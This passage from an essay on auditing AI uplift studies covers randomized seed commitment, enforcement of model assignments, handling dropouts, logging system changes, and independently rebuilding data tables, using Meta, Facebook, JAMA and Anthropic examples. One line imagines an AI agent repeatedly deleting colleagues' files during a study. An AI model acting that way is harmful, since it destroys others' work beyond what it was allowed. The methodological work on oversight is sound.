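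The developer can still get some of the gain if it knows more about the tasks than the registered features capture. Suppose those features explain 40% of the variance and the developer's private knowledge brings the total to 50%. The developer can use the extra 10% to choose a seed that adds about 0.075 log units, which turns 1.2 into 1.29. The adjustment is a useful second defense, but the developer still should not control the seed.

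### Who supplies the randomness

The simplest solution is for the auditor to choose a seed at random, publish its fingerprint before any tasks arrive, and reveal the seed when the study ends. The seed must be fixed this early because an auditor who had already seen the tasks could try 20 seeds and keep the one whose assignments it preferred, just as the developer could. The auditor must also keep the seed secret, because a leak would reveal every remaining assignment.

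Readers who doubt the auditor may prefer a seed that both sides contribute to. The auditor publishes the fingerprint of a secret number, the developer then sends its own number, and the program combines the two into the seed. The fingerprint prevents the auditor from changing its number after seeing the developer's, and the developer has to choose without knowing the auditor's, so neither can control the result alone. Only the auditor can calculate the assignments during the study, but anyone can check them once the auditor reveals its number.

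A version in which both sides reveal their numbers before work begins is weaker, because whoever reveals last can calculate the draw first and, if it is unfavorable, claim a technical fault to get a redraw. A developer that redraws once whenever the first draw is unfavorable gains about 0.04 log units on average, which would raise an estimate of 1.2 to about 1.24.

If the developer and the auditor collude, they can still pick their numbers together. A public source of randomness makes this much harder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule. In NIST's published design, each release contains 512 random bits with a timestamp and a signature. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* gives a procedure for using these releases and lists clinical trials among the applications. The organizers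 publish exactly what they will do and name a future release. When that release appears, they hash it together with their published statement to get the seed.

Panossian (2026) has already used this method in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, which tested whether a theory's format affects the resulting program. Panossian sealed the plan with a timestamp and then took the assignments for 16 pairs from one NIST release, named two hours ahead. The rules allowed no second release and no redraw, and the study would have stopped if the number could not be fetched or verified. Panossian also disclosed three abandoned attempts to seal the plan. Uplift studies should disclose such attempts too, because an unexplained restart could hide an unwelcome draw.

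Even with a public beacon, a developer can redraw the assignment by reordering the task list, because the seed depends on the published statement. It could file 20 versions of the list before the beacon's release and later show only the best one. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, analyze this trick for audits that inspect a random sample of records. In one example, a data holder has 10 bad items among 1,000. The chance that a 10% sample misses them all is 35%, but it rises to 88% if the data holder can secretly make five attempts and show the best. The paper proposes agreeing on a name for the draw in advance and having independent servers accept only one list under that name. If the data holder abandons the draw, it fails the audit. An uplift study can apply the same rule, using its number on the auditor's public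 list as the name.

A beacon with a single operator also requires some trust, because its owner, or anyone who breaks into its machine, could predict or influence the numbers (*Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, 2019). Karamuk and colleagues instead use drand, a beacon run by a network of organizations. It produces a number every three seconds, and a minimum number of its members would have to collude to predict one. An AI company seems unlikely to corrupt NIST to improve an uplift study's results, but drand costs no more to use.

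The bigger drawback of a public seed is that the researchers learn it too. They could calculate their assignments for the next six weeks and use the newest model to start early on tasks assigned to the older one. To prevent this, NIST suggests that the organizers add a secret number that they committed to beforehand. For the example study, the best choice is probably a drand number combined with a secret from the auditor. The researchers then cannot predict the draw, and the auditor cannot choose it even with the developer's help, provided that they file only one task list and one secret.

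### Enforcing the assignment

Fair random assignment is of little use if researchers then use whichever model they like. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to check whether developers followed their assignments. Reviewing recordings takes a lot of work. The team labelled 143 hours by hand to see how developers spent their time, which covered only 29% of the hours worked.

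An AI company can use its own servers to block models that weren't assigned to a task. When a researcher starts a task, the access system can issue a temporary key that works only with the assigned model and expires when the task is finished. To stop researchers from using one task's key for another, the system can limit each person to one open task at a time. But many researchers start a second task while an agent works on the first, so this rule would slow them down and change the work the study is meant to measure. A milder rule would let them keep several tasks open but make each key work only with the files for its task.

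The developer still operates these controls, so the auditor should test them. The auditor can submit a few dummy tasks, request the forbidden model and check that the system refuses and logs the attempt. It can also take fingerprints of both models' files at the start and check them again later, because a model's name in a log doesn't prove which model answered. These checks don't stop a researcher from using a rival company's chatbot on a personal phone, though the developer can block such services on its own network.

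### What the draw cannot control

The draw covers only the tasks that researchers submit, so even a perfect draw would not have recovered the tasks that developers withheld from METR's (2026) second experiment. The auditor can reduce this problem by copying each researcher's task list as it stood before the company announced the study, and picking ten tasks from it at random. Researchers can still refuse a task, but the auditor can then count the refusals and check whether the refused tasks had unusual estimates. The auditor should also set a random order for replacement tasks in advance, so that nobody chooses which ones are used.

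A backlog won't contain everything. About half the tasks in METR's first trial had no formal entry in the project's records, and research ideas are probably even less likely to have one. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people avoid the assignments they dislike.

A researcher assigned the older model can also ask a colleague to put a question to the newest one. The access system can't distinguish this from an ordinary request for the colleague's own task. The auditor can search the newest model's logs for file names and passages of code from tasks assigned to the older model, which would catch careless cases but miss questions that reuse none of that text. Kelly and colleagues recommend matching the unit of randomization to the way participants affect one another. If two researchers constantly help each other, this could mean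 assigning their shared project as a single unit.

Differences in effort are harder to detect. People may work harder when they have the model they wanted, or take extra care with the older one because they trust it less. In medicine, this kind of bias can be much larger than the bias from poor concealment. Wang and colleagues estimate that failing to blind patients exaggerates odds ratios for patient-reported outcomes by 64%, and that failing to blind assessors exaggerates odds ratios for the subjective outcomes they assess by 31%.

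Taking active hours from system logs makes the outcome depend less on what researchers report. A judge who doesn't know which arm a task was assigned to can also apply the completion test that the researcher submitted before the draw, and send back unfinished work, with any further hours added to the total. Neither measure can show whether researchers worked equally hard with both models.

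## Handling dropouts and changes while the study runs

A fair draw makes the two arms roughly alike when the study starts. Over the next six weeks, researchers may use the wrong model, abandon tasks or change teams, and engineers may update the software around the models. The auditor can't prevent most of these changes, but can record them and choose an analysis that allows for them.

### Counting every task in its assigned arm

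In the sample registration, each task counts toward the arm the auditor assigned it to, whichever model the researcher used. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. A task done entirely with the newest model may therefore count as an older-model task. Tasks are counted this way because random assignment makes only the assigned groups comparable. If tasks were grouped by the model researchers chose to use, the groups could differ in difficulty as well as in model.

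Suppose 100 tasks are assigned to the older model, but researchers break the rules and use the newest model on the 20 longest. The true speed-up is still 1.2. An analyst who regroups the tasks by the model actually used will get about 0.71, as if the newest model slowed people down badly, because its group now includes those 20 long tasks. An analyst who throws out the 20 tasks will get about 0.88, because only the shorter tasks remain for the older model. Counting every task in its assigned arm gives 1.16.

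That 1.16 is the effect of assigning the newest model in an office where researchers ignore a fifth of the older-model assignments. To estimate the effect of using the model, the analyst can divide the log difference by the gap in use between the arms. Here researchers used the newest model on 100% of the tasks in one arm and 20% in the other, which gives a log difference of 0.146 / 0.8 = 0.182, or a speed-up of 1.2. This works only if assignment affects hours solely through which model people use. The adjustment raises the standard error from 0.127 to about 0.16, so the adjusted figure is better as a secondary result.

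Medical researchers often regard intention to treat as cautious because ignored assignments usually pull the estimate toward no effect, while a drug's sponsor usually wants to show an effect. An AI company writing a risk report may prefer to show little or no effect. If its researchers use the newest model on half of the tasks assigned to the older model, a true speed-up of 1.2 will appear as about 1.1, and the company can bring this about by not enforcing the assignments. The auditor should therefore publish the share of tasks done with the assigned model next to the main result.

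### When researchers don't finish their tasks

An abandoned task has no final time to analyze. People abandon tasks more often when they dislike the assigned tool, and one developer in METR's second experiment finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

Suppose the researchers in the example finish 98 of the 100 tasks assigned to the newest model and only 70 of the 100 assigned to the older one. If the unfinished tasks would have taken the longest in each arm, a true speed-up of 1.2 will appear as about 0.80, a slowdown. Testing for unequal arm sizes after the study can reveal that tasks are missing, but not how long they would have taken.

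Under the sample registration, the analyst fills in very short and very long times for the missing tasks. Suppose the finished tasks show a speed-up of 1.2, a typical task with the older model takes four hours, and the code fills in either three minutes or 60 hours. The speed-up could then be anywhere from 0.30 to 2.9, a range too wide to be of much use.

The economist David Lee devised a way to narrow the range while studying a job-training program, where wages existed only for people who had found work. His method assumes that assignment affects completion in only one direction. In the example, this means that if researchers would finish a task with the older model, they would also finish it with the newest. Researchers would then finish about 70 of every 100 tasks with either model, 28 only with the newest, and 2 with neither.

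The 98 finished tasks in the newest model's arm are therefore a mixture of about 70 that are comparable with the older model's finished tasks and 28 extra ones. Nobody knows which are the extra ones, but the analyst can try both extremes by trimming 28 of the 98 tasks, or about 29%, from one end or the other. If log times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.9, removing the longest 29% lowers their average by

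0.9 × 0.340 / 0.714 ≈ 0.43

Here 0.340 is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off and 0.714 is the share of tasks that remain. The speed-up rises from 1.2 to about 1.84. Removing the shortest 29% instead raises the average by the same amount, and the speed-up falls to about 0.78. The true speed-up on tasks that either model would finish therefore lies between 0.78 and 1.84, before sampling error. Including sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.6 to 2.4.

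The bottom of that range is hard to believe because it requires the extra tasks to be the quickest ones, whereas people usually give up on long tasks. The parties could agree in the registration that tasks only the newest model can finish take at least as long, on average, as the others. The range would then be 1.2 to 1.84. A developer that proposed this assumption after seeing the results would deserve less trust.

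Lee's assumption can also fail. The newest model might refuse a security task that the older one accepts, or an outage might affect only the newest model. The auditor can look for signs of this by comparing the two models' completion rates separately for short and long tasks. If researchers finish clearly more of the short tasks with the older model, assignment to the newest model probably raises completion on some tasks and lowers it on others.

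Lee's bounds also leave out the tasks that only the newest model can finish, which may be where that model matters most. The completion rate covers those tasks and has no missing data. In the example, completion rates differ by 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 19 to 37. This is much clearer evidence that the newest model helps than any analysis of the hours. The registration should name completion as a secondary outcome so that nobody can leave it out of the report.

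Recovering some of the missing times is better still. When the six weeks end, the auditor can pick 10 of the 30 unfinished older-model tasks at random, and the company can give researchers time to finish them with that model. Each of the ten then represents three unfinished tasks in the analysis. If researchers finish all ten, the study produces a single estimate with a standard error of about 0.15. The extra work would take one person perhaps a week or two. The registration has to allow for this extra round, since the sample plan otherwise ends after six weeks.

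### The Meta election studies

The systems under study can change too, as they did during the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. That study is probably the closest precedent for an audited uplift study, because Meta ran the experiments on its own platforms while outside academics controlled the design.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which Meta's researchers proposed in early 2020. Two academics, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the outside team, and Meta had no say in the choice. The team had 17 members, including Stroud and Tucker. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for taking part. The team registered 16 analysis plans and kept them sealed during the research.

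Each paper's core authors, all academics, had the final say over the plan and the text. Meta could request changes before publication only to protect confidential or personal information or to meet its legal obligations. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that Meta requested no changes to their paper.

Meta's staff handled the raw data, wrote the code that turned platform records into tables, and usually ran the first analyses. The academics reviewed the code, looked at results through screen sharing and, where privacy rules allowed, repeated the analyses on de-identified data inside a secure Meta system. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, carried out the surveys.

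The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who watched more than 500 hours of meetings. Wagner found the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model, because it had "independence by permission" from Meta. In the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner said that the academics never had the raw data on individual users and that Meta had steered which papers came first. Meta's researchers had expected the first papers, mostly experiments, to show small effects, though these papers were also the quickest to finish.

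Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, academics asked for network data (who follows whom), and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. But Andrew Guess, one of the academics, called the project "a successful model" in an announcement from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

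*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that later caused the dispute. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, the researchers gave some users a feed in reverse chronological order and left others with the usual ranking algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. When the first four papers came out, Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization.

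But the algorithm had changed partway through the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the news feed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy news's share of all news views fell by about 24%. For more than half of the experiment, the chronological feed was therefore being compared with an unusually strict algorithm.

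The ordinary algorithm probably still showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the published gap of 41% overstates the difference. If the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% from election day onward and had no effect on the chronological feed, the gap would have been about 32% without them. This figure is rough, because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently and the amount of misinformation in circulation may also have changed.

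The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, that readers should not apply the results to other periods, and that their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Meta had announced the change publicly but the researchers had not discussed it much. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, says the editor decided that the paper needed no correction but published an editorial to warn readers.

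The authors are right about what they measured, and their paper warned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but most readers wanted to know about Facebook's ordinary feed. Meta's defense is only partly convincing, because González-Bailón and colleagues report that the academics asked the company for more details of the emergency measures and did not get them. Meta may well have disclosed that it made changes but withheld what they were and when they took effect.

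The dispute has since widened to include whether the project gave Meta control over the coding of variables. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) reject that charge in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that the studies relied on Meta's own classifiers and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Nobody has shown that Meta changed the feed to influence the research, and it had another, obvious reason to change it in November 2020. But a company that wanted to influence a study could have made the same change, and the registered plans would not have revealed it.

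The changes also affect later papers from the project. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment over the same three months in which showing people less content from untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect on their beliefs or attitudes. Meta has since dropped the fact-checking penalties that the experiment depended on, so nobody can repeat it on the current platform. Likewise, nobody will be able to repeat an uplift study once the company retires the older model.

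### What the auditor should log

Three kinds of record could have exposed the change to Facebook's feed at the time:

- the ranking system's change history, with the date of every update
- a daily test that ranked the same set of posts and compared the order with the previous day's
- the weekly share of untrustworthy content in the comparison group alone

The researchers could already measure exposure to untrustworthy content. Under their registered stopping rule, they would have ended a feed experiment if the treatment raised the untrustworthy share by significantly more than ten percentage points relative to the comparison group. But Allcott and colleagues report only one round of checks, on October 26, eight days before the election. Weekly checks that also tracked the comparison group on its own might have shown the drop in November.

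An uplift study needs such logs even more, because its outcomes are too noisy to reveal a change made partway through. If engineers update the older model's software halfway through the 200 tasks, the speed-up in each half has a standard error of 0.18, so the two speed-ups would have to differ by a factor of about 1.65 for the difference to be statistically significant. Random assignment protects the comparison from a change that helps both arms equally, but not from a change that helps only one arm.

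| What to log | Where the auditor gets it | How an unnoticed change could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Fingerprints of the model files, and server records of which version answered each request | A quiet upgrade of the older model shrinks the measured speed-up |
| Prompts and tools | Change history of the standing instructions, safety filters and agent software | Software tuned for the newest model makes the older one look worse |
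| Compute limits | Usage caps, queue times and limits on how long each model may reason | A cap on the newest model during a large training run makes it look worse |
| Outages | Server status records | Researchers switch models or abandon tasks in one arm |
| Staff moves | Dated list of participants, their teams and their managers | Tasks go unfinished or pass to someone faster |
| Deviations from the plan | The auditor's own entries, made on the day | Readers can't tell a planned analysis from an improvised one |

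The company's systems should send these entries to the auditor automatically. Meta's researchers reportedly answered precise questions, but an auditor who doesn't know that a safety filter has changed won't think to ask about it. The entries can go into the same signed log as the assignments. The public version may need to omit details, but it should always give each change's date, general type and affected arm. Guess's readers would have learned a lot from even a bare list of 63 dated changes to one arm.

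Recording the date of each change also helps to separate its effects from those of other changes. Lazer told Northeastern University's news service that Facebook had "pressed many buttons" and that nobody could say which had mattered.

As a backup to checking the fingerprint of each model's files, the auditor can send the same 20 short coding problems to both models every morning and record their scores and response times. The fingerprint stays the same when engineers rewrite a model's standing instructions or reduce its reasoning time, but a large change of either kind would probably show up in the test results.

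Most deviations are minor. Allcott and colleagues list more than a dozen, including survey questions cut for lack of space and an analysis dropped for lack of time. In a more serious one, the team attached the wrong advertising data to the Instagram sample and noticed only after it had cut the links to users' identities to protect their privacy. It could recover the correct data for only 13% of those participants. The auditor of an uplift study should therefore check that the timing logs, model records and assignments match before the company deletes the key that connects them.

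### Who can pause, amend or stop the study

The registration should specify who makes these decisions. Either party should be able to pause new assignments immediately, for example during a security incident or when one model is unavailable. The pause should apply to both arms, and the auditor should decide when both models are running as registered again.

The developer can propose an amendment, but the auditor should decide whether to accept it, and whoever decides should not have seen results by arm. If someone has to watch the results for signs of harm, such as an agent that keeps deleting colleagues' files, the auditor can assign a separate person to do this and report only whether the study has crossed a registered limit. Large medical trials use independent monitoring committees in much the same way.

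A developer that stops the study early should have to give a dated reason, and the auditor should then publish the results so far. The auditor should also be able to stop the study if the study can no longer answer its question, for instance because the developer has shut down the older model.

Suppose in the third week the company finishes a much better agent tool and wants all its researchers to use it. The auditor can ask the company to keep the tool out of the study for the remaining three weeks. If the company refuses, the next best option is to add the tool to both arms on the same day and report the speed-up before and after that date as well as overall. The auditor should not let the company add it only for the newest model, because the later tasks would then measure the combined effect of the model and the tool.

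## Running the auditor's analysis on the raw data

When the researchers in the example study finish their last task, the developer's servers hold thousands of timing records, model requests and code changes. Somebody has to turn these into a table with one row for each of the 200 tasks before the registered analysis can run. Whoever builds that table can change the result without touching the registered code, sometimes with one line in the script that exports the data.

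### From four systems to one table

A data set's lineage is the history of where each number came from and what people did to it. In the example study, the numbers come from four systems, and whoever builds the table has to make a choice about each one.

| Source system | What it supplies | Choice | Possible effect on a true speed-up of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task tracker | Task descriptions, dates and completion | Does a later bug fix belong to the original task? | Rises to 1.34 if fixes take 15% of the hours with the newest model and 5% with the older one, and the table omits them |
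| Model access logs | Which model answered each request | Do requests without a task number count? | Falls to 1.16 if researchers use the newest model on a fifth of the older model's tasks, while the logs appear to show perfect compliance |
| Code repository | Code changes and the dates colleagues accepted them | Does a task need an accepted change to count? | Moves either way, because failed tasks and tasks without code drop out |
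| Time records | Keyboard, mouse and prompt activity | How long can a pause last before the clock stops? | Rises to 1.5 in the case below |

Suppose a typical task takes 240 minutes with the older model, including 30 minutes of pauses in which the researcher reads the model's work for five to fifteen minutes at a time. With the newest model the task takes 200 minutes, including 60 minutes of such pauses, because the model writes more before it stops. The speed-up is 240/200, or 1.2, if the pauses count as working time, and 210/140, or 1.5, if every pause longer than five minutes is excluded. Neither rule is obviously wrong, and the sample registration takes active hours "from the timing logs" without mentioning pauses, so the auditor should have the parties add a rule before the study starts.

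Even a filter that treats both arms alike can bias the result. An engineer might delete all times above eight hours, assuming someone forgot to stop the timer, and all times below one hour as too trivial to count. If typical tasks take four hours with the older model, deleting the long times reduces the estimate of a true 1.2 speed-up to about 1.11, and deleting the short ones as well reduces it to about 1.07. The estimate shrinks because the upper cutoff removes more older-model tasks and the lower cutoff removes more newest-model tasks, and these account for much of the difference between the models.

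The damaged table would look normal, with 72 tasks in one arm and 74 in the other. The registration forbids exclusions after assignment, but the registered code can't detect exclusions made before it ran.

The auditor can catch this by starting from its own assignment log, which lists all 200 tasks, and attaching the developer's records to it. A task with no time record then leaves a blank in the table instead of disappearing. The code should also print the number of rows after every step and count the records that match no task. Total hours are another check. All 200 tasks should take about 1,100 active hours, but the 146 left after the two filters take only about 520. Roughly half of the work would be missing, and the auditor would be very likely to notice this when comparing the table with the model servers' request logs.

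### Facebook's missing users

Facebook once accidentally left half of its American users out of a research data set in much the same way, and nobody noticed for about a year and a half. The data went to Social Science One, a consortium that gave academics access to company data. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, describe how the project processed about an exabyte of raw data (a billion gigabytes) into more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses. Researchers worked with those numbers instead of the raw data.

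In February 2020, Facebook gave researchers data from which it had accidentally dropped every US user whose political leanings it could not detect. At least 110 researchers received the data, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Dozens of papers relied on the data. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to their published paper explaining that it covered only the half of US users who had a political score.

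Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem in August 2021. That month Facebook had started a public report on the most-viewed posts and pages (*Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*, 2021). *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) describes how Giglietto compared the research data with Facebook's public figures and found that they did not match. He could do this without the raw data because he had a second, separately produced figure for the same thing. He was lucky that Facebook happened to publish one. An auditor should ask for such figures at the start, for instance the totals that the developer's finance staff use to charge teams for computing.

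The flawed data had produced an earlier warning sign. In an addendum to their research note, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) explain that their estimate of fake news's share of clicks on Facebook links had been 10%, while two other methods both gave 7%. They had wondered whether differences such as phone and desktop use might explain the gap, but the estimate fell to 7% when they used the corrected data. People can usually think of an innocent reason for a small mismatch, so the auditor should set a limit in advance, perhaps 2%, beyond which the developer has to trace the cause.

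The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so deliberate deception is unlikely. A filter that Facebook had disclosed distorted the estimates more. The data set left out web addresses with fewer than 100 public shares, and people share fake news more readily than other links. In a representative sample of users, Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 2.5% of clicks, but 7% when they counted only the addresses in Facebook's data set. Researchers could measure the filter's effect because they knew about it, but they could do nothing about the missing users until someone found the error.

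### Why rerunning the developer's code is not enough

If a careful inspector had rerun one of those papers' code on Facebook's table, it would have produced the published numbers. Economists call a result reproducible if running the original code on the original data gives the same result. Reproducing a result can expose bugs, lost files and numbers typed in by hand, but not faulty data in the table, because the inspector starts from the same table as the authors.

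Even this limited test catches many discrepancies. Christophe Pérignon co-founded cascad, a French nonprofit that checks whether research results are reproducible. His paper *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* describes a project in which 168 research teams answered the same questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. Running the teams' code on the same raw data reproduced their results exactly only 52% of the time. An AI company's engineers may keep tidier code than finance researchers do, but nobody should assume that a published figure matches the output of the script behind it.

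cascad also shows that outsiders can check results from data they may not take away. Since 2020 it has worked with CASD, a French public data center that holds confidential records on people and firms. A cascad reviewer sets up the same software as the researcher, runs the researcher's code on the original data, compares every number in the tables and every curve in the figures, and writes a report on any discrepancies. The reviewer works in a separate secure environment at CASD, not in the one where the researcher did the work. CASD counts more than 30 of these certifications since the pilot. For papers in economics journals, cascad reports to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper has passed.

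The checks are cheap. Pérignon cites an estimate that 12 leading economics journals would pay about $763 per paper if each had its own verification team, or $330 if they shared one. Checking an uplift study would cost more, since the auditor also has to learn how the developer's systems write their records, but the cost would still be trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

The arrangement depends on CASD holding the data and having no stake in the findings. An AI developer also holds the data, but it runs the machines and cares a great deal about the result. The auditor of an uplift study should therefore use its own code to rebuild the table from the four source systems before comparing it with the developer's version. The developer can then explain any differences. The rebuilt table can still contain false entries, because rebuilding it does not test whether the source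 records are true.

### Freezing the code before the data arrive

Like the registered analysis, this code has to be finished before the auditor sees any outcomes. Synthetic data, meaning invented records in the same format as the real ones, make this possible. The work can go as follows:

1. The developer describes every field in the four systems, including its units, its time zone and what the system writes when a value is missing.
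2. The auditor invents records in that format and plants faults in them, such as duplicate entries, overlapping sessions and a task with no hours.
3. The auditor writes one program that builds the table and runs the registered analysis. It tests the program on 1,000 invented studies with a known speed-up of 1.2. The estimates should center on 1.2, and about 950 of the 95% intervals should contain it.
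4. The auditor freezes the program by packing it together with the exact versions of the software it needs, and publishes the fingerprint of the package before the first task begins.
5. During the study, the developer sends the auditor a fingerprint of each system's new records every night.
6. When the study ends, the developer copies the relevant records into an extract, using queries that the auditor has written or read. Both sides record the extract's fingerprint.
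7. The frozen program runs on the extract inside the developer's systems while the auditor watches. It checks the fingerprint first and stops if it doesn't match.
8. A member of the developer's security staff reads the output for secrets, and the agreed summaries go to both sides at the same time.

Packaging the software with the code in step 4 makes it easier to recreate the computing environment later. Pérignon describes rebuilding authors' computing environments as one of the most difficult and time-consuming parts of cascad's work.

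The nightly fingerprints make it hard to change past records unnoticed. Without them, a developer that disliked the result could edit three weeks of timing records and then make a valid fingerprint of the edited extract. But the fingerprints can't show that the records were complete or correct when they were made, so the auditor also needs the row counts and totals.

Real records nearly always contain something that nobody thought to include in the invented data, so the program will probably crash the first time it runs on them. A trial run on records from the practice weeks before the study will catch some of the problems. To find the rest, the auditor can shuffle the list of assignments and run the program on the real records with the shuffled list. Every record then passes through the code, but the speed-up it prints is meaningless, so the auditor can fix bugs without learning which fix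 would favor which model. Once the program runs cleanly, the auditor publishes the list of changes and a new fingerprint, restores the true assignments and runs the program once more.

The parties have to agree on the summaries in advance because harmless numbers can reveal private ones when combined. If the average time is 5.00 hours for 100 tasks and 4.95 hours for 99 of them, the remaining task took 9.95 hours. An engineer who knows which task it was then knows how long a colleague spent on it. A reasonable list of summaries would contain the main estimate and its interval, the registered secondary outcomes, the row counts, the missing values in each arm and the totals to be compared with other records. The program can be set not to print an average for any group of fewer than, say, five tasks.

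### Where the code should run

The auditor can work on site, send code for the developer to run (remote execution), or take a copy of the data away.

| Method | What the auditor sees | What the developer exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | The source systems, and the staff who can explain them | Much of its current research, to a few people under nondisclosure agreements | Every auditor with access is a possible leak |
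| Remote execution | Agreed summaries and error messages | Very little | The auditor can't tell what is missing from the extract |
| Data copy | Every row in the copy, with freedom to try new analyses | Everything in the copy, for good | The developer chooses what goes into the copy and may blur it |

Remote execution suits a careful developer best and would be enough if the auditor could trust the extract. But it would not have exposed Facebook's mistake, because code run on a table missing half the users would have run normally and returned believable summaries.

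A copy of the data gives the auditor the most freedom, but companies rarely hand over sensitive records unaltered. Facebook added random noise to the Social Science One data to protect its users. King and a co-author, who developed methods for analyzing those data, warn that such noise can shrink an effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign. Suppose the developer in the example study adds noise to the logarithm of each task's time, with a standard deviation of 0.9, as large as the real variation between tasks. The 95% interval around an estimated speed-up of 1.2 then widens from 0.94–1.54 to 0.84–1.71. If the developer instead swaps the recorded model on a random tenth of the tasks, a true speed-up of 1.2 will appear as about 1.16. An analyst can correct for noise of a known kind and size, but cannot recover the lost precision.

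Of these methods, only on-site work lets the auditor trace a number back to the system that produced it. An auditor who finds 30 tasks with no timing records can ask the engineer who runs the timer, and may learn that it failed on certain laptops. On-site work also exposes the most of the developer's internal information, but an uplift auditor needs to see only four systems and six weeks of data on twenty researchers, which is much less than METR saw at Anthropic.

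The best arrangement is probably a mixture. Two or three auditors work on site to check the queries and the extract, and the frozen program then runs there and releases only the summaries. The developer reveals little that a competitor could use, and the auditor doesn't have to accept a table without checking the data behind it.

### A medical journal's demand for outside analysis

In July 2005, the medical journal *JAMA* began to require that an academic statistician independently analyze the data from any industry-sponsored trial it published. This followed a series of scandals in which drugmakers had hidden, omitted or manipulated unfavorable trial data (American Medical News, 2013). Catherine DeAngelis, the editor at the time, wanted the statistician to be a university employee so that, if anyone questioned the statistics, she could call the statistician's dean and ask for a review (quoted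 in Applied Clinical Trials).

Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, counted the trials in three leading journals for three years before and three years after *JAMA*'s rule. Trials with industry money or supplies fell from 107 to 63 in *JAMA*, or from 60% to 47% of its randomized trials. In the two journals without such a rule, they rose from 155 to 196 (*New England Journal of Medicine*) and from 106 to 129 (*The Lancet*).

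The most likely explanation, as Wager and colleagues suggest, is that companies submitted their trials to other journals. They could not confirm this because they had no figures on submissions by funding source. Trials with joint industry and public funding also fell from 23 to 5 in *JAMA*, which fits this explanation poorly, because academics usually analyze those trials anyway and the rule should hardly have affected them. Wager and colleagues also did not measure whether the trials that *JAMA* did publish became more accurate, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

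No other major journal adopted the rule, and *JAMA* dropped it in June 2013. The new editor, Howard Bauchner, pointed to better reporting standards. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) took the decision as proof that company-sponsored science is of very high quality. That doesn't follow, because a journal losing trials to its rivals has another reason to drop such a rule. *JAMA* kept the right to request a trial's full data set and run its own analysis. Company analysts still took part in 47% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

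An AI company can avoid an outside analyst even more easily than a drug company could avoid *JAMA*, because it can publish an uplift study on its own website or look for a more lenient auditor. The requirement therefore needs to come from all the serious auditors together, or from a regulator.

### What the figures behind Anthropic's risk reports showed

METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports show how much a published sentence can differ from the numbers behind it. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

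In the original survey, 11 of the 16 people answered "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with the other five, and four then indicated that the model fell short. The fifth never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had miscounted this missing answer as a negative one. The published sentence therefore implied that all 16 had given negative answers, when the correct count after the follow-up was 15.

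METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also objects that Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied higher risk, which could bias the results. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had received only summaries of those conversations. The review assumes that Anthropic will correct the sentence, and METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. One answer out of 16 wouldn't have changed that conclusion, but nobody could have found the error from the published total. An uplift study that surveys its researchers should store each first answer unaltered, record any later answer beside it and leave missing answers blank.

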